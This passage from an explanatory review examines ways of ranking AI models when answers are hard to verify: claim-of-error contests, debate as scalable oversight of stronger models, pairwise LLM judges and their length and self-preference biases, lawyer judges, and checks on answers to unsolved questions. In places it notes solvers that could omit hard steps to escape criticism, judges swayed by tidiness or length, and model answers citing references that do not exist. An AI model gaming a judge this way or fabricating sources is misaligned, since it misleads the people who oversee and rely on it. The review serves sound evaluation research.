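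The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.976 for GPT-3.5. This score combines the share of the claims it upheld that were valid with the share of valid claims that it upheld. With 95.3% agreement, this is the score to expect if GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4 hardly ever both rejected a claim, so the comparison shows little about whether GPT-3.5 can recognise a false accusation.

Concessions also make judging easier. Under the judges' instructions, a concession by the answerer confirms the claim, and a judge can apply this rule without understanding any mathematics. In one dispute reproduced in the paper, an answer called the Hilbert-Schmidt norm the "trace norm", which is a different way of measuring the size of an operator. The answerer admitted the mistake, and every judge except GPT-3.5 upheld the claim. GPT-3.5 voted for the answerer, although it wrote at the end of its explanation that the critique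 was valid.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a weak judge can usually follow a clearly located error when most accusations are true. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study superhuman mathematics directly, so they use weak models as a proxy. A mathematician judging a much stronger model might have to assess a persuasive false claim about ideas she has never seen. The proxy doesn't test this, because the experts could understand the mathematics and much of it was probably in GPT-3.5's training data.

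A better test would give the judge as many false claims as true ones, for example by having strong models attack answers known to be correct. The organiser should then report separately how often the judge upholds true claims and how often it rejects false ones.

### When the author misses an error

All seven other models can challenge the author's answer, but only the author can challenge the opponent's. If the author overlooks a mistake in the opponent's answer, the opponent wins.

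This did happen. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers to the same question that nobody had proved wrong, and looked for pairs that could not both be right:

| Pair of models | Incompatible pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 11 of 60 | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5 and each of the four strongest | 9 of 62 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and each of the four strongest | 9 or 10 of about 152 | 6.0–6.6% |
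| Any two of the four strongest | 0 or 1 of about 260 | 0–0.4% |

Each pair of incompatible answers contains at least one wrong answer that checking missed. The true number of missed errors could be higher, because two models that make the same mistake give compatible answers.

Even so, the missed errors may not have changed the overall totals much. If GPT-5.4's marks in the earlier table apply to all 1,897 attempts, it would accept about 1,200 answers, close to the 1,226 that won. (Mistakes in opposite directions could still cancel out in these totals.)

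Missed errors distort scores more in a match between two models, because each model's score as a solver depends on how well its rival finds mistakes. Suppose A and B each answer 60% of the other's questions correctly, but A finds 90% of B's mistakes while B finds only 30% of A's. A then gets credit for 88% of its answers (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70) and B for 64% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10), a gap that comes entirely from A being the better critic.

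With eight models, any two solvers share most of their critics, which reduces this distortion. An organiser with only two contestants should use the same outside critics for both. However, more critics make more false accusations. If each of seven critics has an independent 2% chance of getting a false claim upheld, a correct answer has a 13% chance of being rejected (1 − 0.98⁷).

Marro and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks also rely on imperfect substitutes for correctness, while their method makes the imperfection explicit and keeps a record others can audit. They also treat finding errors as part of the ability they test, and include it in the author's rating.

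### Answers that are too obscure to check

A solver could try to avoid criticism by leaving out the difficult part of its argument, so that the critic has no false step to point to. The obscurity rule prevents this by letting the critic win if it identifies a serious gap, such as a major claim with no justification, an undefined symbol, or a computation too long to check in the time allowed.

Under this method, a correct answer can lose if it is given without a justification. If B had written only "1,152, by computer search", A could have claimed that nobody could check it. Explaining the search during the debate would not have helped B, because the judges are instructed to treat a justification supplied at that stage as proof that the critic was right.

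This problem could get worse as models improve. The more capable a solver is than its judges, the more often its correct arguments will skip steps that are easy for it but hard for the judges to follow. The rule may then penalise the strongest model on the problems that best demonstrate its ability.

If the organiser wants to know who gets right answers, she can let a solver fill the gap once, then judge the repaired version. If she wants answers that people can check, she can keep the rule as it is. Either way, she should report losses due to unclear answers separately from losses due to errors.

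### Questions that drop out

Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each area. The four strongest models succeeded in all 44 areas. GPT-4o succeeded in 37, Llama 4 Maverick in 35, Phi-4 in 15 and GPT-3.5 in 8. In 35 of GPT-3.5's 36 failures, the question and answer passed its own review, but another model found a fault and the judges agreed.

As a result, the four strongest models wrote 176 of the 271 surviving questions (65%) instead of half. Each was rated as an author on 308 attempts by opponents, while GPT-3.5 was rated on 56. GPT-3.5's author rating excludes the 36 of its questions that it failed to answer well enough, so it is based only on the remaining questions, which were probably easier.

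Marro and colleagues argue that an ill-posed question has no meaningful difficulty, so including it would contaminate the ratings. This is a good reason to leave faulty questions out of the solvers' ratings. They also warn against interpreting an author's rating outside the contest. For authors, though, the organiser should publish the share of valid questions beside the rating, because a reader might otherwise think that GPT-3.5 writes usable questions as reliably as GPT-5.2.

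Dropping unresolved disputes could also distort a comparison, since the questions people can't settle are likely to be the hardest. This had no effect here, because all 1,897 rounds on valid questions produced a winner. In a field where experts often fail to reach a decision, the organiser would need to check whether dropping disputes removes more of one model's good answers than the other's.

### Fields where errors have no witness

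Some wrong answers contain no short excerpt that proves them wrong. For example, an answer might claim that some whole number has a certain property without naming the number. If the claim is false, a critic would have to rule out every whole number to refute it. Marro and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, along with subjective evaluation. They tested the method only on mathematics and caution against extending it to ethical reasoning, creative writing or policy analysis.

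In some fields, critics can prove only some kinds of error. In a history essay, a critic can prove that a date is wrong by producing the document, but may have no way to prove that the essay exaggerates one cause of a war. A contest that counts only proven errors would then favour an essay with accurate dates even if it misjudged the causes. Before using the method in a new field, the organiser could collect wrong answers that experts have already diagnosed and count how many contain an error that a checker could confirm from an excerpt.

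### Does debate help the judge?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Marro and colleagues use debate more narrowly, to turn a vague accusation into a claim that a judge can check.

Early experiments often compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But a consultant forced to argue for a falsehood is a weak baseline. Comparing debate with the judge's unaided answer is a harder test.

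Two 2024 studies of debate gave different results. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks with no hidden information, and on those tasks judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. A judge in a head-to-head evaluation normally sees the whole problem and both answers, so the result without hidden information is more relevant.

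*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup close to judging a claim of error. A strong model solved a programming or visual logic problem and defended its answer. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and argued its case. Neither copy was assigned a position to defend. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct, and tests or hidden solutions established whether it actually was.

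The table shows how much the judge's score improved when the judge had the critic's input as well as the solver's. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers.

| Task | Solver and critic (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points |
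| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |

The two small differences could easily be chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. The gap in solving ability didn't predict the result, since Qwen3-4B was further behind its solver than Qwen3.5-35B was. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

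Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange with rebuttals.

These findings raise doubts about two features of the contest run by Marro and colleagues. Telling judges that a concession proves the claim encourages them to rely on the concession when they could test the witness. The five turns of debate may also use more compute without making the verdict more accurate.

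Getting a correct verdict from a debate is harder when the judge can't check either side's claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and models as judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements, and then chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

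| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The 16-point gain for individual people is substantial, but it raised their accuracy to only 57.6%, and guessing would score 50%. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people. If that was the group's size, the margin of error is about 10 points, and their accuracy after the debate can't be clearly distinguished from guessing. The models' results shown here are for judges the researchers had not prompted to hold a particular belief. GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not.

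The people in this study could not verify a statement about aviation policy in the 1970s from the transcript alone, whereas a judge in the dispute over the equation could check that 17 = 4 × 4 + 1. The study is therefore a better guide to fields where judges cannot check a claim of error directly than to mathematical disputes.

Carro and colleagues also let judges discuss a case before deciding. In panels of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. An organiser who uses a panel should choose different models and record each judge's vote before the judges see one another's views.

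Some judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus for the judge to verify. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's result by 6.3% on average but lowered the results of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers left out a second pair because the judges' ability made no significant difference with that pair.

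When a judge can confirm an error by checking specific evidence, such as a counterexample, an organiser could start with one written critique and tell the judge to check that evidence before voting. If the judge upholds too many deliberately false critiques in a trial, the organiser could add a reply from the solver.

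## Asking a judge which answer is better

Searching for errors takes critics, a checker and sometimes a human expert. Showing a judge both answers and asking which is better takes much less work, and an organiser can do it even in fields where errors can't be proved with checkable evidence. But a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to compare two answers to it.

A judge can sometimes identify the better answer without being able to work it out. In the dispute over the equation, model B counted 18 solutions for the prime 17 and 72 for the prime 73. A judge that doesn't know the counting rule might still notice that B added one to 17 but subtracted one from 73, although both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It could then prefer A's 1,152 without being able to derive that number. But it could also prefer B's 1,296 because B explained it at greater length, and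 the organiser couldn't tell the reason from the verdict alone.

### Ranking models by a judge's choices

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested whether such choices can rank models by accuracy. Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks that have answer keys but did not show the keys to the judge. GSM8K covers school mathematics, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and BIG-Bench Hard mixes several kinds of reasoning task. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are difficult multiple-choice tests, but they removed the options so that the models had to write out their answers.

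The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It was given two models' answers to the same question and had to pick the one it was more confident was correct, with no ties allowed. Remeli and Hardt collected between 5,000 and 115,000 of these choices per benchmark, used them to estimate Bradley-Terry strengths for 10 to 27 models, and compared the resulting ranking with the models' true accuracy.

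On four of the benchmarks, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.9, with only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. SimpleQA was harder because the judge, gpt-oss-20b, can answer only 4.9% of its questions. On that benchmark, the judge put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order when it chose between answers, and 38.2% when it marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect. A random ranking would average 50%. The comparison covers only 11 models, or 55 pairs, so the judge's two error rates represent 11 and 21 mistakes.

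The table shows the share of model pairs that each of four judges ranked in the wrong order, calculated from the published correlations. In each cell, the first figure comes from pairwise choices and the second from single marking.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | phi-4 | gemma-3-27b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 6% / 5% | 5% / 55% | 6% / 17% | 14% / 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9% / 7% | 24% / 47% | 16% / 31% | 9% / 16% |
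| SimpleQA | 22% / 38% | 42% / 74% | 38% / 16% | 9% / 2% |
| GSM8K | 7% / 5% | 21% / 41% | 15% / 15% | 7% / 6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% / 5% | 8% / 28% | 13% / 19% | 6% / 8% |

(The paper's appendix gives a slightly lower correlation for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA than its main text, which is why the table has 22% instead of 20%.)

With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, single marking was slightly better on the four easier benchmarks, so only the SimpleQA results support pairwise choice. The results with phi-4, a Microsoft model, support it more strongly. Phi-4's single marks were close to useless on three benchmarks and worse than random on SimpleQA, while its pairwise choices gave a good ranking on two benchmarks and a usable one on two more. Pairwise choice is therefore less risky when the organiser doesn't know how good the judge is.

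One likely reason is that a comparison needs no pass mark. Suppose a lenient judge is 80% confident in a correct answer and 70% confident in a wrong one. It will mark both as correct, but will pick the right one if it has to choose. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) makes a similar argument about human observers, who need careful training before they can rate things on a common scale and whose ratings may still drift from one day to the next.

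Leniency doesn't always ruin single marking. Google's gemma-3-27b accepted 91.3% of the SimpleQA answers it judged, yet its marks ranked the models better than its head-to-head choices did. It rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models and only 1.2% to 2.2% of those from the three most accurate. Without an answer key, nobody could have known that the models it rejected more often were the less accurate ones.

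The comparison on SimpleQA was also somewhat unequal. Some models, especially Claude models, often declined to answer, and phi-4 marked 76.7% of these replies as incorrect, which lowered those models in its ranking. Remeli and Hardt left such replies out of the pairwise contest, which made the judge's task easier there.

### Pairs with no right winner

In the earlier example of two models that solve 10% and 5% of the problems, a judge's preference among wrong answers was enough to make the weaker model win. Such preferences could affect many of the comparisons in Remeli and Hardt's data, because almost 60% of their pairs are not decisive, meaning that both answers are right or both are wrong, and the judge still has to pick one.

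Yet the more accurate model tended to win these pairs too. When Remeli and Hardt discarded every decisive pair and ranked the models on the rest, only 16% of model pairs were ranked in the wrong order. The judge can't have been responding to correctness, so some other feature of the answers must have been correlated with the models' accuracy.

Part of the explanation is that some models don't stop after their final answer. They repeat its last sentence, or invent a new question and answer that too. Remeli and Hardt call this echo. A model they used as a detector found echo in 65% of the answers on BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from none of GPT-4o's to 97.8% of the tiny Qwen3-0.6B's. In nearly half of the non-decisive pairs, exactly one answer had it.

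To test whether echo influences a judge, they took 500 pairs without it and appended three copies of the question and answer to one side. The judge, OpenAI's o3, had chosen answer A in 65% of the original pairs. It chose A in 29% of pairs when echo was added to A, and in 81% when echo was added to B. In 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the same change had no clear effect.

The judge, o3, relied on correctness when it could and otherwise on tidiness, which happened to favour the better models. An organiser comparing two of the strongest models available can't assume the same will happen, because such models rarely repeat themselves by accident and whatever cue the judge uses instead may favour either one. Remeli and Hardt also did not test models trained to produce answers that a judge would prefer.

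The judge's preferences between two right answers or two wrong ones matter more when the models are close in accuracy. Suppose exactly one answer is correct in 42 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks it 90% of the time. If model A is correct in 36 of these pairs and model B in 6, A gets 33 wins from them, and it wins the match if the judge prefers it in more than 29% of the other 58. If A is correct in 23 and B in 19, A gets about 23 wins and needs more than 47% of the rest, so a slight preference for B's style would reverse the result.

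### Correcting for style and self-preference

One remedy is to estimate the judge's tastes and subtract them. Remeli and Hardt added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − w·x))

Here x is a difference between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and w is how strongly that difference sways the judge. Fitting the model estimates w together with the strengths a and b. For style, they used each answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For self-preference, they recorded whether each answer came from the judge's model family.

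The corrections changed the rankings only a little, with some improvement on MMLU-Pro. This is fair evidence that the measured style features distorted the rankings only slightly on these benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about self-preference. With a single judge, every answer from a given model has the same family label, so the judge's choices, however many there are, cannot distinguish a bias toward its own family from those models being better. To measure this bias, an organiser needs judges from several families or some problems with known answers.

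The result has other limits. Before ranking, Remeli and Hardt removed models whose answers they often couldn't parse, models that scored no better than a low baseline, and one of any two models whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. The last filter removed 22% of the models on average, and with them the close comparisons that were most likely to go wrong. When they repeated the GSM8K test without this filter, with 41 models instead of 27, the share of model pairs in the wrong order rose only from about 7% to 9%. But that share covers all pairs, including many with a large gap, and it counts a mistake between the top two models the same as one near the bottom.

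All the questions had answers, usually a few words or a number, that a program or model could match against a key. Also, a ranking based on a judge's choices can't show that every contestant is bad.

### Does the judge need to be a good solver?

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges do better on questions they can answer. They had 11 models mark answers one at a time on 21 sets of questions. They scored each judge with the F1 measure described earlier, applied to the answers the judge accepted as correct. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8% on the questions it had answered correctly itself and 32.7% on the others. Nearly every judge showed a large gap in the same direction.

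Most of that gap may have nothing to do with the judge's knowledge. The questions a judge gets wrong tend to be hard, so most of the answers it marks on them are wrong too. A judge that knew nothing and accepted every answer would have an F1 score of 89% if 80% of the answers were right, and 33% if 20% were. These are almost exactly Llama's scores. On average across the tests, each real judge also accepted too many answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

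Lin and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between solving a question and marking an answer to it correctly, this time holding constant whether the marked answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. They cite one earlier study that found a strong link and another that found the two abilities need not go together. Remeli and Hardt's results also suggest that solving ability is a poor guide to judging ability. On MMLU-Pro, o3's choices produced a worse ranking than those of the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. Phi-4 and gemma-3-27b both did very poorly on SimpleQA, yet they produced very different rankings when they marked answers to its questions one at a time.

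Solving ability counts for more when each judge is given its own answer to the question as a reference. Lin and colleagues found that this raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it improved the marking of judges that could answer more than half of the questions. The method is dangerous on harder problems, because a judge that has wrongly counted 1,296 solutions will reject the correct count of 1,152 and reward any contestant that made the same mistake. Lin and colleagues tested it only on single answers, so its effect on pairwise choices is unknown.

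*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges can struggle even when given the right answer. Four models scored 224 handwritten exam solutions by high-school students, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Qwen 3.5 Plus was off by two or more points on 26.3% of the solutions, GPT-5.2 on 41.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 48.7%. When a second person re-marked 50 of the solutions, no score differed by two or more points.

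The four judges did better on solutions written by models imitating students than on students' own work. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of large errors fell from 28.7% on the students' work to 12.8% on the models'. Head-to-head evaluations compare models, so the second figure is more relevant, and errors on students' work shouldn't count heavily against the method. But some of the mistakes would matter in any contest that judges reasoning. Of Gemini's 64 large disagreements with the human marker, 20 were over logical gaps, which Gemini tended to excuse.

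These results don't contradict Remeli and Hardt's. A judge that gives every solution two points too many would fail the exam marker's test completely but still rank the solutions perfectly. Awarding the right number of points for partly correct work is also harder than choosing between two short answers, one of which is plainly wrong.

### Close pairs and far pairs

A common test of a judge is to swap the order of the two answers and see whether it still picks the same one. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the single rate usually reported over all pairs is a poor guide to how well the judge ranks. A changed verdict suggests a real mistake when one answer is much stronger, but it means little when the two are nearly equal, because the choice is then close to a coin toss.

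In one study, six small models compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, seeing every pair in both orders. Human ratings were the standard. On the readability texts, GPT-5.4-mini made the same choice in both orders for 96% of the pairs that people rated furthest apart and 66% of the closest ones. The model gemma-3-4b was consistent on only 22% of all pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings agreed with the human ranking about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69).

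Across the six judges and two tasks, consistency on far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with 0.25 for close pairs. The correlation for all pairs together was 0.56, which could be chance with only 12 data points.

How often two equally good models produce a close pair depends on the kind of question. On a mathematics problem, one model will often be right and the other wrong, which makes a far pair. Their essays will mostly be close pairs, and the judge's quirks may then decide which one wins. Brocai and Becker didn't test answers by competing models, but they expect close pairs to matter less where answers are objectively right or wrong and more on leaderboards whose top models perform almost equally.

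An organiser should therefore not reject a judge because of its overall rate of changed verdicts. For problems with definite answers, she can measure how often the judge picks the right answer in decisive pairs from solved problems. She can separately measure which model it favours in the other pairs.

### When the judges are lawyers

Human experts seem the natural judges when no program can check an answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, assess answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase.

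Nobody can look up the right answer to such a task, so the researchers built in differences in quality by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. For some tasks a lawyer chose the better answer in each pair, and for others the lawyer scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

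| | Choosing between pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Intended better answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 looks much more impressive than the 66.9% behind it because pooling the judgments cancels out many individual errors. Each task and pair of quality levels received 17 judgments on average. If 17 lawyers each have an independent 66.9% chance of being right, their majority is right about 93% of the time. The pooled choices actually put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order. Pooling doesn't help the rubrics in the same way if their criteria miss the intended differences. The two answers received the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion.

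Pooling also can't remove a bias that the lawyers share, and they may have shared a preference for longer answers. The answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers made 300 of the choices again after the researchers had regenerated the weaker answer to make it longer than the excellent one. The share of choices favoring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

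If being longer helps the excellent answers as much as being shorter hurts them, they would win about 57% of the time at equal length, halfway between the two figures. That is not far above the 54.2% from the rubrics, although the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. They caution that a longer legal answer may deserve to win because it covers more, and that rewriting may have changed the weaker answers in other ways. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a web page by Snorkel AI, the company that recruited most of the lawyers, gives only the original comparison, not the length test.

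Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the intended answer 74.3% of the time, while those with 20 years or more did so 55.7% of the time. The senior lawyers may have cared less about length or had a different idea of good legal work. The groups are too small and the standard too artificial to conclude that the senior lawyers judged worse.

The same caution applies to the eight models that Yang and colleagues tried as judges. All eight recovered the intended order better by choosing between answers than by using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended answer 89.0% of the time, far more often than the lawyers, but a judge that always picked the longer answer would have done so 99.3% of the time.

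### A judging procedure

An organiser who decides to use a judge can limit these problems with a fixed routine:

1. Remove the contestants' names from the answers, convert them to plain text, and cut anything that follows the final answer.
2. Show the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.
3. Ask for a reason first, naming the step or claim that decides the matter.
4. Then ask for one of four verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, both are wrong, or "cannot tell".
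5. Count a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Otherwise, record a draw.

Reversing the order matters because an answer's position can strongly affect the judge's choice. On the readability texts, gemma-3-4b changed its choice in 78% of pairs when the order was reversed, almost always choosing whichever text came first. If model A's answer always came first and the two models were otherwise equal, A would win about 89% of the contests (78% plus half of the remaining 22%). The organiser also can't rely on a fixed correction learned from another task. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its choice, it nearly always favoured the first text on the readability task but the second on the essays.

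A judge can recognise the style of its own model family even when names are hidden, so it should come from a company with no model in the match. Two judges from different companies are better still. If they pick different winners, the result depends partly on the judge, and the organiser should read the disputed pairs of answers herself. The best way to keep length from swaying a judge is to set a word limit in the rules of the match, because shortening an answer afterwards may remove part of its argument.

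"Cannot tell" and "both are wrong" are separate verdicts because the second is a claim about the answers, which the organiser can check on a sample. Allowing draws loses any information the judge's taste might have given about non-decisive pairs, but in Remeli and Hardt's data part of that information reflected only tidiness. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were draws. In its simulation with five models, however, the pairwise rankings had a correlation of 0.8 with the models' average rankings when half the results were draws. The organiser should publish the share of draws alongside the ranking.

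A stated reason doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. The judges in Mao and colleagues' study analysed every solution before scoring it and still made large errors. But reasons let the organiser sort the verdicts by whether their reasons can be checked. She can pass "The second answer divides by zero in line 4" to a checker, as in a contest decided by claims of error, but not "the first answer is more thorough". She can then recalculate the result using only the verdicts with checkable reasons, and if the winner changes, the judge's taste decided the match.

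### Pairwise choice or single marking

Comparing two models takes two questions per problem, whether the judge marks each answer separately or compares the pair once in each order. With ten models, marking answers separately takes 10 questions per problem, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, Remeli and Hardt got good rankings by sampling only 20% to 30% of the possible pairs.

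The organiser can choose between single marking and pairwise choice by trying both on solved problems from the same field, using answers from the competing models. Single marking is better if the judge accepts most of the right answers and rejects most of the wrong ones, because it can mark both models wrong on the same problem. If the judge accepts nearly every answer, pairwise choice is better. The organiser should expect either method to do worse in the real contest than in the trial, because solved problems are probably easier to judge.

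For work such as a legal memo, where no single test measures quality, choosing the better of two answers is quicker than scoring each with a rubric and may also be more accurate. A rubric can still be useful as a supplement, because the judge can use it to list what the losing answer was missing.

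## Comparing models on problems nobody has solved

Organisers can test their judges on solved problems, but they may care most about unsolved ones. A model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist yet, and a correct solution is useful whichever model wins. But both models will usually fail, and when one claims a solution, there is no known solution to compare it with.

### Collecting questions that people left unanswered

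Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built a set of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people answer each other's questions. They started with about 3 million questions from 80 sites and narrowed them down in three stages:

1. Simple rules removed questions that were less than two years old, had any answer at all, or had attracted few views and votes. This left 33,916.
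2. GPT-4o attempted each question, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, assessed the question and the attempt. A question stayed if o4-mini found it clear, objective and solvable in principle, gave GPT-4o's answer at most a 40% chance of being right, and gave an expert at most a 70% chance of solving it. This left 7,685.
3. People reviewed the remaining questions and chose 500, of which 395 are in science or mathematics.

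Unanswered questions aren't always hard. Some are requests for the title of a half-remembered book, which a model that can search the web might find quickly. The second stage may also put models that resemble GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because it removed questions that GPT-4o seemed to answer well.

### Screening answers without a key

Experts can't read every answer to 500 hard questions, so a model screens them first. In the main procedure, o3 infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real one, checks for factual and logical errors, and then judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It makes each judgment three times, and an answer continues only if all three are favourable.

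Nie and colleagues expected models to be useful for checking answers to unsolved problems because checking an answer may be easier than finding one. They tested the idea on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with known answers, and hid those answers from the models doing the checking. o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but was right about 65% of the time when it judged other models' answers. Across a series of increasingly capable models, accuracy at checking rose faster than accuracy at solving.

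These two percentages are not directly comparable, because a checker only has to say yes or no. If the other models did no better than o3, at least 80% of their answers were wrong, and a checker that rejected everything would have beaten o3. A checker's accuracy on such answers can also rise just because it becomes stricter. In a further test, only about 13% of the answers were right, and the published figures imply these rates:

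| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 97% | 87% | 24% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| o3, full procedure | 34% | 11% | 82% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 87% |

The stronger model, o3, was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the simple prompt, it accepted right answers 34 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 10 points for o3-mini. The experiment is evidence that checking ability improves as models do, but weaker evidence that it improves faster than solving ability.

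The full procedure rejected two thirds of the right answers, and only 31% of the answers it accepted were right. An accepted answer to an unsolved question is even less likely to be right, because models answer fewer of these questions correctly. If 1% of the answers were right and the procedure accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, about 3% of the accepted answers would be right.

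### When people check the answers

For 144 of the 500 questions, at least one model's answer passed the screening. By 22 September 2025, experts and some of the people who had posted the questions had checked answers to 91 of these and confirmed answers to 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. The true success rate may be higher than 10 in 91, because wrong answers are easier to refute than right ones are to confirm, so wrong answers were more likely to get checked.

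| Model | Answers that passed screening | Checked by people | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |

UQ ranks models by the number of answers confirmed as correct, which puts o3-pro ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4 to 3. But people had checked 46 of o3-pro's answers and only 10 of Gemini's, so 9% of o3-pro's checked answers were right, compared with 30% of Gemini's. Either model may also have given right answers that the screening rejected.

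The project's website showed the same 10 solved questions in June 2026. By then GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, with 88 answers passing the screening, but none had been confirmed and it ranked sixth of nine models, according to UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*. A shortage of reviewers may explain its rank. An answer that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in August 2025 was still labeled "Needs Human Verification" ten months later, according to UQ's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page.

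Nie and colleagues advise against ranking models by pass rate, although doing so would avoid the wait. They had six checkers rank five models on questions with known answers, and four of the five models came first under at least one checker. The strongest checker reproduced the true order, but on unsolved questions an organiser doesn't know the true order and so can't use it to identify the best checker.

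To compare two models, experts should examine both answers to a question if either answer passes the screening. They should also examine a random sample of the questions where neither answer passed, to estimate how many right answers the screening missed.

### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, don't ask a model whether a solution is right. They measure how much the solution helps a model solve related problems with known answers:

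1. An expert writes one or two variants of the problem, with answers. Each variant should be easy for someone who understands the original.
2. A model receives the original problem, a proposed solution to it, and one of the variants.
3. The model attempts the variant repeatedly, and a program compares each final answer with the known one.
4. The share of correct attempts, averaged over the variants, is the solution's score.

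If model A's solution led to 40 correct attempts out of 64 and model B's led to 22, A would win with a score of 0.63 to 0.34.

Son and colleagues tested this on 70 research problems written by mathematics faculty. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by models, four of them right and five wrong. The table compares their method with an ordinary judge that gives each solution a mark from 1 to 10. Each method used 64 runs, so the new method's better results didn't come from using far more computing.

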